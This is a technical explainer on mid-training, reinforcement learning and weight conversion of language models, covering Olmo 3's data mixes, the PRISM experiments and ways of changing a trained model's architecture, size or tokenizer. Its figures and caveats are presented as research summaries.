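Good data are scarce, so Ettinger and colleagues save small, valuable sources for mid-training, where they make up a larger share of the tokens. Olmo 3's largest set of synthetic mathematics has 10.7 billion tokens, which would be 0.2% of a 5.5-trillion-token pretraining run but is over a tenth of the 100-billion-token mid-training mix. The final mix is about 19% mathematics, 20% code, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning and 6% instructions. The remaining third is filtered web pages and scientific documents, which keep the mix close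 to the original pretraining data.

Later training is also less likely to overwrite what the model learns during mid-training. The drawback is that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training, including any benchmark questions in the data. The Olmo team therefore searched the mid-training data for benchmark questions and removed them.

Some of the mid-training data still resembled test questions. To build one of the mathematics sets, the team had a model write 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. A short training run on this set, mixed with web text, raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The data didn't include the test questions, but the gain probably overstates how much the model improved at mathematics in general.

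Mid-training also includes a lot of distillation. Much of the worked reasoning in Olmo's mix came from stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

### Many short runs from one checkpoint

Because the decay is short, a developer can copy one checkpoint and finish each copy on different data. Testing five mid-training mixes of 100 billion tokens each on a shared 5.5-trillion-token pretraining run takes 6 trillion tokens. Five separate runs from scratch would take 28 trillion.

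The Olmo team tested individual sources with even shorter runs, which it calls microanneals:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the new source and mix them with 5 billion tokens of web text.
2. Train a copy of the checkpoint on this mix while the learning rate decays.
3. Train another copy in the same way on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.
4. Compare the two, which separates the effect of the new data from the effect of the decay.

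Adding multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit discussions raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about 3 points over the web-only run. With one source, mathematics scores rose far more, by 18.5 points on MATH and 27.4 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But the team measured those gains from the checkpoint before the decay, so they include any effect of the decay and the extra web text.

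The team tried 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals. It then ran five rounds of full 100-billion-token tests, each combining the promising sources from every subject, and fine-tuned the resulting models on instructions. Between the first and last rounds, the base models' average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and their mathematics score from 47.4 to 57.1. The fine-tuned models' average rose less, from 35.2 to 37.3.

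The tests also showed what each choice of data gives up:

| Mid-training mix | Mathematics | Code | Non-science multiple choice | Written answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions and answers | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

If every mathematics microanneal used 10 billion tokens, this search used 1.3 trillion tokens, including the five full rounds. That is more than a fifth as many as pretraining used. But the search added little calendar time, because the team ran the tests on earlier checkpoints while pretraining continued.

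Outsiders can use the same method on published checkpoints. *KletterMix* (2026), which presents a collection of German text, reports five runs from one Olmo 3 checkpoint that differed only in the collection's share of the training mix. Each run covered 12 billion tokens on a single machine with eight GPUs. By the 6ND rule, that's about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run, or less than two days at the speed Meta's GPUs reached on Llama 3.1.

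A developer can also merge the branches by averaging their weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that averaging three copies, trained on the same data in different orders, always did at least as well as the best single copy. The copies share a starting point but end with different noise in their weights, and averaging cancels some of it. The Olmo 3 team used this effect to check on its 32-billion-parameter model during pretraining. A trial learning-rate decay would have taken too much compute at that size, so the team instead averaged four checkpoints saved 1,000 updates apart.

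The branches can also train on somewhat different data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three copies of a 16-billion-parameter model, each trained on a variant of the Olmo mix. Averaging the three equally produced a better model than any of them. But the variants differed only in a few science and reasoning subsets. DeepSeek's specialists differ far more and don't average well.

### Extending the context

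Developers also use this late part of training to lengthen the text a model can handle. Most models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the network. For a token at position m, pair j turns by the angle:

m × b^(−2j/d)

Here d is how many numbers there are and b is a large constant. Pairs with small j turn quickly and help distinguish neighbouring words, while pairs with large j turn slowly and encode distances of thousands of tokens. If pretraining used sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, the slow pairs at position 50,000 would turn to angles that did not occur in pretraining.

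Position interpolation fixes this by dividing every position by the same factor. Extending the context from 8,192 tokens to 65,536 requires a factor of 8, so position 50,000 gets the angles of position 6,250. But neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a step apart, which makes them harder to distinguish. A later method, YaRN, compresses the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones mostly unchanged. The developer then trains the model on long documents so that it learns to use the new range. Llama 3.1 405B used 800 billion training tokens to extend its context from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, while Olmo 3 used 100 billion for a smaller extension.

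Mid-training on short text can make a model much worse at handling long text. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study of mid-training, trained IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model on mathematics and code in stretches of 8,192 tokens. The model's score on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, stayed high at that length but fell from 59.1 to 6.5 at 128,000 tokens.

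Another 1,000 updates on long text brought the score back to 38.4. The researchers got the best result, 42.2, by first averaging the weights, with 15% from the original model and 85% from the mid-trained one, and then doing the long-text training. This recovered most of the lost ability, but not all of it.

### One name for several stages

Developers disagree about what mid-training includes. Tu and colleagues note that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 team used the term for adding long documents and more languages, while the Olmo 2 team used it for learning-rate decay on selected data. Yi-Lightning's developers meant a transitional period in which the data mix shifts gradually.

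The main experiments in *PRISM* are continued pretraining under Tu and colleagues' definition, which requires mid-training to be continuous with the original run. Runwal and colleagues instead started from finished base models that other teams had released, and chose their own general data to limit forgetting. The label matters less than the fact that a developer can add this kind of training to somebody else's model long after its original run ended.

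### Gains before and after RL

*PRISM* covers seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each trained on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science reasoning and chat. That is about 0.2% of the text used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then applied RL to most of the models. The table gives scores for three of them, with science data in both stages:

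| Model | Stage | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 2.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| | After mid-training | 36.4 | 5.8 | 21.0 |
| | After RL | 39.8 | 13.2 | 36.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Base | 9.0 | 2.1 | 22.6 |
| | After mid-training | 48.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| | After RL | 51.3 | 17.6 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.6 | 0.1 | 26.9 |
| | After mid-training | 41.3 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
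| | After RL | 48.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 |

Most of the mathematics gain came from mid-training, and most of the science gain came from RL. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has four choices per question, so guessing would score 25%. All three base models scored close to that, and two still did after mid-training.

The mid-training data determined how much reinforcement learning (RL) could improve science scores. With the same RL data, leaving science out of mid-training lowered the final science scores by 11 to 16 points. Runwal and colleagues credit the science data with a gain of 17 to 28 points, but that range seems to include gains that RL produces even without it. Adding science to the RL data instead changed the scores very little.

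Reinforcement learning worked much less well without mid-training. Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. Llama and Mistral stayed near zero throughout on AIME, a school mathematics competition. Nvidia's Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME without mid-training, and the researchers suspect its pretraining had included more mathematics.

Mid-training improves models partly by teaching them to write longer reasoning. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that Granite's average answer to a set of mathematics problems grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training, while its success rate rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. A base model that averages 120 tokens per answer produces few examples of long reasoning for RL to reward. Mid-training teaches the model to reason at length by training it on reasoning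 that other models wrote.

Mid-training may need even fewer than 27 billion tokens. On a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, 10.5 billion tokens raised the mathematics average from 26.3 to 40.2, and tripling that amount added only about two more points. The code score peaked at the smallest amount tested.

*PRISM* compares RL with and without mid-training, but it doesn't hold total compute fixed. The mid-trained models had trained on 27 billion more tokens and had seen a lot of reasoning from stronger models. The results therefore show that this extra training is very useful to small open models, but not that the same compute would have been wasted on more RL.

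#### What the models kept

Runwal and colleagues say that mid-training preserves general performance, and their average scores mostly support this. On a set of six standard tests, Granite's average rose from 66.2 to 66.5 and Llama's rose by about 2.5 points. But the average for Mistral Small, the largest model at 24 billion parameters, fell by 5.5 points.

However, one of the six tests is GSM8K, which mid-training on mathematics improves. Granite's GSM8K score rose from 56.3 to 74.2, while its average on the other five tests fell from 68.1 to 64.9. It lost more than 5 points each on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs. Web text in the mix seems to have limited the forgetting without preventing it, much as replay does in continued pretraining.

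The researchers also found that mid-training changed more than 90% of Granite's weights by at least 1%, while RL changed about 4% by that much. When they applied RL directly to the base model, it changed the weights about as much but achieved far less. This fits the idea that RL makes small adjustments to existing abilities, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish the cause.

### RL alone on a fixed budget

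*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment that does control for compute. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem as a chain of calculations and then turned it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. The number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

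The researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. They then spent a fixed budget on mid-training, RL or a combination, always using problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare the two, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

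T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

One RL problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, uses as much of the budget as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

On the problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving 80% of the budget to mid-training and 20% to RL produced the best success rate on a single attempt. On the harder problems, giving RL most of the budget worked better. In this setting, mid-training taught the model to handle slightly longer chains of operations, and RL extended them further.

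RL alone could also extend the model's ability if the training problems were of the right difficulty. Ability here means the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised this share on problems harder than those in pretraining. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL only made the first attempt more reliable, regardless of which problems it trained on. This agrees with the formula for the ideal self-teacher, in which an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

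The same was true of unfamiliar stories. RL could get the model to apply its arithmetic to a type of story that had made up 1% of pretraining, even though the pretraining examples were all very simple, but not to one that had made up 0.1% or less.

These results are cleaner than those in *PRISM*, but they come from tiny models on one kind of problem. Mid-training also had more information, because it used complete solutions, while RL had to find them by trial and error. Mid-training's advantage might be smaller with fewer good solutions to learn from.

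#### Why Llama responds poorly to RL

Researchers noticed in 2025 that RL improved Alibaba's Qwen models much more than Meta's Llama models. The OctoThinker project, by Wang and colleagues, tested whether earlier training explained the difference by mid-training Llama models on structured reasoning and then applying RL. According to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting models performed comparably to the stronger Qwen models.

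OctoThinker used a small version of the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. It kept the learning rate constant for the first part of mid-training, then lowered it quickly while training on worked reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of general instruction data made RL more stable, and the *PRISM* team adopted the idea.

Llama's poor response to RL therefore seems to come from its training data rather than its architecture, and a developer can fix it without training a new model from scratch. *PRISM* supports this with a different data mix, since Llama scored above 20% on AIME after mid-training and RL. But neither project shows what Alibaba put into Qwen, so similar data earlier in Qwen's training is only a plausible explanation for its head start.

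### Does mid-training need a separate stage?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the boundaries between stages are a convention. Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning already use the same loss. The researchers put RL in the same form by having the model attempt each problem several times and then training it on its correct attempts:

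weight of a correct attempt = 1/p̂

weight of a wrong attempt = 0

Here p̂ is the share of attempts at a problem that were correct. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4, and if all 8 are correct, each gets a weight of 1. The total weight is 8 either way, so hard and easy problems count equally as long as at least one attempt is correct. If none is, the model learns nothing from that problem.

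A developer can mix web text, selected data and the model's own attempts in one training run. Song and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model, using 20 billion tokens of pretraining text, 510 million tokens of worked puzzles, and reinforcement learning (RL) on new combinations of the same reasoning steps. They compared a staged version, which used these in sequence, with a unified version, which mixed the worked puzzles into the last part of pretraining and again into RL.

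With the same number of RL updates, the best unified models beat the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. They also showed less forgetting before RL. Their loss on ordinary text was close to that of a model with no mid-training, while even the best staged model's loss was clearly higher.

Staged and unified training perform more similarly when total compute is equal. On puzzles of the sizes used in training, staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. The team also seems to have tried more unified configurations than staged ones, which gives the best unified result a slight advantage.

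A second experiment used a model with 760 million parameters and more realistic data. Mixing up to 5% mid-training text into RL on mathematics reduced forgetting and barely changed mathematics scores, but it lowered accuracy on code. When the researchers then applied RL on code, every mixed model finished with higher accuracy than the staged model. The staged puzzle model from the first experiment had also performed better before RL and worse after it, so the mid-training mix that gives the best base-model scores may be the wrong choice.

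The experiments therefore give good reason to overlap the stages, at least in small models trained with RL on one task at a time. A late, separate decay still has a practical advantage, because a developer who finds better data after pretraining can rerun a short final stage in days, as the Olmo team did. If the developer had put the selected data into the main run earlier, replacing them would mean going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating more of the training.

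## Can a new architecture, size or tokenizer be given to a model already trained?

Weight conversion can change a trained model's design, which continued pretraining and mid-training mostly leave as it is. Developers have given trained models more efficient attention, more or fewer parameters, a new vocabulary and even a different order of generating text, usually with less than a tenth as many tokens as the original run. Few researchers have also trained a model with the new design from scratch, so it's harder to say whether converted models are as good. In the comparisons that exist, the model trained from scratch often catches up if it gets enough tokens.

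### Copy, initialise, repair

A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers for the token, which makes it fairly easy to swap one part and keep the others. A conversion usually has four steps:

1. Copy every weight that still has a place in the new design.
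2. Initialise the new parts so that the model's output changes as little as possible. They can start as copies or averages of old weights, or with an output of zero, which adds nothing to the running list.
3. Train the new parts alone, often to imitate the parts they replace, while the copied weights stay frozen.
4. Train the whole model, either on ordinary text or by distillation from the original.

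Some conversions skip the third step. *GQA*, a 2023 paper from Google, skipped it when making a change to attention that is now very common. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the current query with all the earlier keys, and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. When it generates text, it has to keep every earlier key and value in memory and read them all again for each new token, which is slow.

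Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. To convert a model with 64 heads into one with 8 groups, the developer averages the key weights within each group of eight heads, does the same with the value weights, and trains the model for another 5% of the original steps. The converted model averaged 47.1 on the paper's tests, compared with 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per example instead of 1.51. The team didn't train a grouped-query model from scratch for comparison, but found that models with a single set of keys and values for all heads were less stable when trained from scratch than when converted.

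### DeepSeek-V3.2's sparse attention

DeepSeek made a bigger change to a much bigger model. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 131,072 tokens needs about 8.6 billion comparisons per head in each layer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a sparse version that compares each token with only the 2,048 most relevant earlier ones, which cuts the comparisons 32-fold, to about 270 million.

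The model needs a cheap way to find those tokens. DeepSeek added a small component called the lightning indexer, which gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer has a few small heads of its own. For each head j, it multiplies the query qⱼ by the earlier token's key kₛ, replaces a negative product with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight wⱼ. It then adds the results from all heads to get the score. For example, two heads with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and products 2 and −1 give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but it does far less arithmetic per pair than full attention and uses low-precision numbers.

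DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, an updated version of DeepSeek-V3 that could already handle 128K tokens. A new indexer would choose tokens at random, and attention restricted to random tokens would ruin the model. The first stage, the dense warm-up, therefore left full attention switched on, froze all the old weights and trained only the indexer. For each token, DeepSeek added up the attention that all the heads paid to each earlier token and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. With this distribution pₜ as the target, training minimised a KL divergence:

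L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ))

This is distillation inside one model, with the old attention as the teacher and the indexer as the student. The warm-up took 1,000 updates of 16 sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The model's output didn't change during this stage, because nothing used the indexer's scores yet.

In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights for 15,000 updates of 480 sequences each, or 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned only from next-token prediction, while the indexer continued to learn only from the KL divergence, now restricted to the selected tokens. The learning rate was 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, the same as at the end of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so there was no re-warming. Both stages used the same data mix as the earlier context extension to 128K tokens.

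Together the two stages used 6.4% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's original training run, which processed 14.8 trillion in about 57 days. At that speed, the two stages would take between three and four days. They probably took longer, because long sequences need more compute per token.

DeepSeek then gave the sparse model the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus and found similar scores on standard benchmarks. Users who compared anonymous answers also rated the two models similarly. In an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. These results are good evidence that the conversion did little harm. The four-point gain may not come from sparse attention, though, because the converted model had also trained on 946 billion more tokens from a long-document mix, and DeepSeek didn't report results for a full-attention version with the same extra training.

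*IndexCache* (2026) points out that after the conversion, the indexer's compute still grows with the square of the text's length, and in very long texts it accounts for a significant share of attention compute. The paper reduces this compute by reusing one layer's selections in other layers. *LatentIndex* (2026) applies the same two-stage recipe to a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a different kind of indexer.

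### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention goes further and stops storing the earlier tokens separately. Here are the two calculations side by side, with o for the output:

Full attention: oₜ = Σₛ exp(qₜ · kₛ) vₛ / Σₛ exp(qₜ · kₛ)

Linear attention: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, then oₜ = Sₜqₜ

S is a table of numbers with a fixed size, so the memory doesn't grow with the text. The model adds each new token to the table and reads from it with the query. Both versions need a query, key and value for each token, so a developer can copy the weights that produce them. *Super Apriel* (2026) credits a 2024 project, Mamba-in-the-Llama, with showing that this works on an academic budget. But a fixed table can't hold every detail of a long text, so linear models are worse at looking up exact facts. Most conversions therefore keep a few layers of full attention.

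Which layers keep full attention matters a lot. In *Jet-Nemotron*, an Nvidia project, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and built a network with both full and linear attention in every layer. They trained it by picking one or the other at random at each update, then searched for the best places to keep full attention. Only two layers were critical for MMLU, the general knowledge test, and two or three for retrieval. Choosing the layers this way instead of spacing them evenly raised the MMLU score from 52.8% to 55.8%. Their new type of linear attention added less than a point over the best existing type.

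The final model keeps full attention in 2 of its 28 layers and attention to nearby tokens in another 2. The other 24 use the new linear attention. Gu and colleagues first froze the feed-forward blocks and trained the rest by distillation on 50 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on 350 billion more, with extra mathematics and code.

| Test | Original Qwen2.5-1.5B | Converted, 50 billion tokens | Converted, 400 billion tokens |
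|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 34.9 | 49.6 |
| Retrieval | 72.4 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Common sense | 59.4 | 59.5 | 62.0 |

The middle column comes from the design search, so the layers and test sets may differ slightly from those of the finished model. Still, it suggests that the conversion itself lowered scores by a point or two on most tests and a little more in mathematics. The later gains probably come more from the extra data than from the new attention. The converted model also has 2 billion parameters rather than 1.5 billion.

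The model generates text 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it came from, at 2,885 tokens per second instead of 241 with 64K tokens of context. The paper's headline figure of 47 times is a comparison with Qwen3-1.7B. The search for the right layers now takes much less compute. *DASH* (2026) reports doing it in minutes on one GPU, with converted versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that beat the released Jet-Nemotron models at long-text retrieval.

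### Splitting a model into experts

A developer can also turn an ordinary model, in which every weight processes every token, into a mixture of experts, which is called upcycling. For example, the developer might replace each feed-forward block with eight copies of it, called experts, and add a small router that picks two of them for each token. The router starts with random weights, but the model's output is unchanged at first because the experts are identical, so a weighted average of any two gives the original output. As training continues, the experts process different tokens and become different from each other. The new model has far more parameters, but each token passes through only about 1.75 times as many as before.

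The trouble is that the experts all start in the same place. If the original model trained for a long time, its feed-forward weights are already close to the best values for a single block, and the copies are slow to specialise. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, fitted this formula to their experiments:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E

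D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the original model, D₂ is the number used after the split, and N is the size of the original model. The part with D₁ and D₂ has the same form and trade-off as Liew and Kato's formula for continued pretraining.

Liew and colleagues then asked when a mixture of experts trained from scratch catches up. They define a threshold, D*, as follows. Train the original model on D* tokens and the converted model on another D*. If a new model trained from scratch on only D* tokens does equally well, the first half of the work was wasted. Their approximation for eight experts with two in use is:

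D* ≈ 4 × (N/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln(N/10⁹)) billion tokens

The threshold is a tiny token budget by current standards. It is about 25 billion tokens for an original model with 100 million parameters and 4 billion for one with 1 billion. For 7 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes tested, it would be about 1.2 billion.

But the threshold assumes equal training before and after the split, and most developers who upcycle start from a model that has already trained for much longer. For a 1-billion-parameter original trained on 100 billion tokens, the same fitted constants imply that the converted model stays ahead until it has trained on roughly 50 billion more tokens and the new model has trained on the same number. The published constants are rounded, so the true crossing point could easily be half or twice that. So upcycling a well-trained model is worthwhile only for a fairly short run,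 after which training from scratch is better.

Liew and colleagues' formula allows for two earlier results that disagree, because the number of tokens a model trained from scratch needs to catch up with an upcycled one depends on the model's size and both token budgets. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found in 2022 that it needed about 120% of the original model's training tokens, while Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2024 that it needed less than 100%. Liew and colleagues also find that a developer with no existing model should train the mixture directly. Busbridge and colleagues found much the same for distillation when the teacher serves only one student.

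The original models in these experiments had at most 1 billion parameters, and the main results measure loss on web text. The direction of the result seems reliable, but I wouldn't use the formula to plan a large run.

### Adding layers

Model growth makes an ordinary model larger without splitting it into experts. The simplest method is to copy the whole stack of layers and place the copy on top. Another is to insert new layers whose output starts at zero, so the larger model at first behaves exactly like the smaller one.

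In 2024, Du and colleagues used stacking to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached the same loss with 194 billion tokens as a conventionally trained model did with 300 billion. They stacked the layers after only a short period of training, though, so this is more a way to speed up a new run than to enlarge a finished model.

### Cutting a model down

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing the parts that seem to matter least. Nvidia's Minitron method has two main ways of doing this. Depth pruning removes the consecutive layers whose removal least harms the model's performance on test text. Width pruning keeps all the layers but makes each one narrower. It runs sample text through the model and removes the channels with the weakest output. The smaller model then learns from the original by distillation.

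Minitron is meant for developers who sell several sizes of one model. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes training only the largest from scratch and pruning it to make the smaller ones. Nvidia made two models of about 4 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, using 94 billion training tokens for each, while Meta had used 15 trillion to train the original. An earlier paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), reports that an 8-billion-parameter model pruned from a 15-billion-parameter one performed about as well as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

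That paper also gives the compute per training step for a family of three models: 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 8-billion and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the 4-billion. If all three trained for the same number of steps, the two smaller ones would use 46% of the total compute. Pruning could therefore save at most 46%, because the largest model still needs its full training run.

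Comparing a pruned model with other companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because the training data differ. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made the direct comparison. They trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters with several methods, and retrained each result on 50 billion more. They also trained models of the same smaller designs from scratch, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests:

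| Pruning method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and heads | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

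Every pruned model beat the model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. With 250 billion tokens, training from scratch overtook both Minitron versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its lead only when it removes individual weights. In their table, however, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA also stayed ahead, and they remove whole channels or layers. On most hardware, removing individual weights doesn't make the model run faster.

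Matching the number of tokens also favours pruning, because the larger original model takes more compute to train per token. By the 6ND rule, the pruning route took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, while training the smaller model on 250 billion tokens took 6.8 × 10²¹. With equal compute, the smaller model could have trained on about 400 billion tokens. However, Xu and colleagues retrained the pruned models on plain text, without the distillation that Minitron normally uses, which may have made them perform worse.

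The advantage also shrinks as more of the model is pruned. When depth pruning removed 81% of the parameters, the model did no better than one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens.

### Changing the tokenizer

A new tokenizer directly affects only the weights for the vocabulary entries, one set for reading tokens and one for predicting them. Together, these sets have 4.2 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B, about 1% of the model, but they make up about 13% of the 8-billion version. The remaining weights can keep their shape, but they were trained on the old tokens.

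The main difficulty is finding good starting numbers for the new entries. If the old tokenizer split "teapot" into "tea" and "pot" and the new one keeps it whole, a simple choice is to start the entry for "teapot" at the average of the entries for "tea" and "pot". The developer can then use the original model as a teacher. Ordinary distillation needs matching vocabularies, so researchers have developed versions that compare the two models over the same stretch of text instead of token by token.

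*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went as far as converting Olmo 3 7B to read bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, so the model's input shows how each word is spelled, which an ordinary model has to learn indirectly. But a text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens, so running the full model on every byte would be very slow.

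Bolmo avoids this by grouping the bytes into patches of roughly a word each. A small new network reads the bytes, another new part decides where each patch ends, and Olmo's original layers process the patches. A second small network turns the results into predictions of single bytes. Bolmo keeps all of Olmo's main layers and its table of input tokens, and has about 4.5% more parameters than Olmo.

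Where a patch should end can depend on the text that follows. Olmo's tokenizer ends a token after the "r" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". Earlier byte models had to place each boundary without seeing the next letter, so they couldn't reproduce the tokenizer's boundaries. Bolmo uses the next byte to place boundaries when it reads a prompt, and predicts each boundary along with the next byte when it writes.

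Bolmo's training used 39.3 billion tokens in two stages. The first used distillation to recover Olmo's behaviour, and the second trained the whole model. Bolmo was much better than Olmo 3 at questions about spelling, somewhat better at code on average, and competitive on standard tests. It also scored 16.5 percentage points higher on science and mathematics than BLT 7B, a byte model trained from scratch. Bolmo inherited the benefit of Olmo 3's newer data and much longer training, so this isn't a fair test of the two approaches. It mainly shows how hard it is for a small team with an unusual design to keep up by training from scratch.

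Minixhofer and colleagues also found that some of Olmo's later improvements carry over to Bolmo without more training. Because the two models' main layers have the same shape, a developer can take the change that post-training made to Olmo's weights and add it to Bolmo's.

### Changing the order of writing

The models described so far generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with text in which many or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several passes, using the tokens on both sides. It can fill in several at once, which may make it faster.

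To convert an ordinary model into a diffusion model, the developer lets attention use later tokens as well as earlier ones and moves all the predictions one position along. The move is needed because an ordinary model predicts token 8 at position 7, while a diffusion model predicts it at position 8. With this shift, the old weights already give sensible guesses, and further training teaches the model to use later tokens. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) traces the method to Gong and colleagues, who converted GPT-2 and Llama models using fewer than 200 billion tokens.

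*LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports conversions of models with up to 100 billion parameters. An abrupt switch could lose much of what the model had learned, so the team made the change gradually. At first the model filled in short blocks of text, still working through the blocks from left to right. The team then enlarged the blocks until one covered the whole sequence, trained the model at that size for a long period, and shrank the blocks again to make the finished model faster.

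The order of the changes can also matter. *UNIFUSION* (2026) compares ways of turning GPT2-small into two kinds of diffusion model, one that hides tokens and one that replaces them with random others. Converting it directly to random replacement worked about as well as converting it to hidden tokens first. But converting it to random replacement and then to hidden tokens gave much worse text with the same amount of training.

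### Why a conversion can understate a new design

The repair runs are short compared with the original training:

| Conversion | What changed | Repair tokens | Share of original pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GQA* | Keys and values | Not given in tokens | 5% of steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Attention limited to selected tokens | 946 billion | 6.4% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 24 of 28 layers to linear attention | 400 billion | About 2% |
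| Minitron 4B from Llama 3.1 | About half the parameters removed | 94 billion | 0.6% |
| Bolmo 7B | Tokens to bytes | 39 billion | 0.7% |

The copied weights received more than nine-tenths of their training in the old design. In Jet-Nemotron, for example, the feed-forward blocks were trained to work with full attention and stayed frozen throughout the design search. This puts a new kind of attention at a disadvantage if it would work best with different feed-forward weights. Distillation adds to this disadvantage because it rewards the new parts for behaving like the old ones, even where the new design could do something better.

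Converting a finished model also comes too late to reduce its pretraining, because the model has already been trained on all its tokens, including the 35% that a design like Olmo Hybrid's might have saved.

Gu and colleagues accept that the designs they found may not be the best for training from scratch. They argue that conversion is still a good filter, because a design that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. Their argument is plausible for small changes to attention, but for the reasons above, the filter could reject a good design that works badly with the old weights. Checking for this would require training some of the rejected designs from scratch, at least on a small scale.

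For sparse attention, converting a trained model may not be so different from training one from scratch. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that attention patterns change so quickly early in training that an untrained indexer picks the wrong tokens and slows learning. The developers therefore start with a short period of full attention even when training a sparse model from scratch, and they use the same warm-up to convert models that are already trained.

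## Which abilities depend on what a model saw early in pretraining?

Weight conversion can change a model's architecture, but the copied weights still reflect what the model learned from its original data. If some abilities develop properly only when a model sees the right data early in pretraining, a developer whose model missed that data has to train a new one from scratch.

You can test whether an ability depends on early data by giving the same data to two models, one from the start of pretraining and the other only near the end or afterwards, and matching everything else. If the late model catches up, an existing checkpoint would have been good enough. If it stays behind however long it trains, the ability depends on when the model saw the data.

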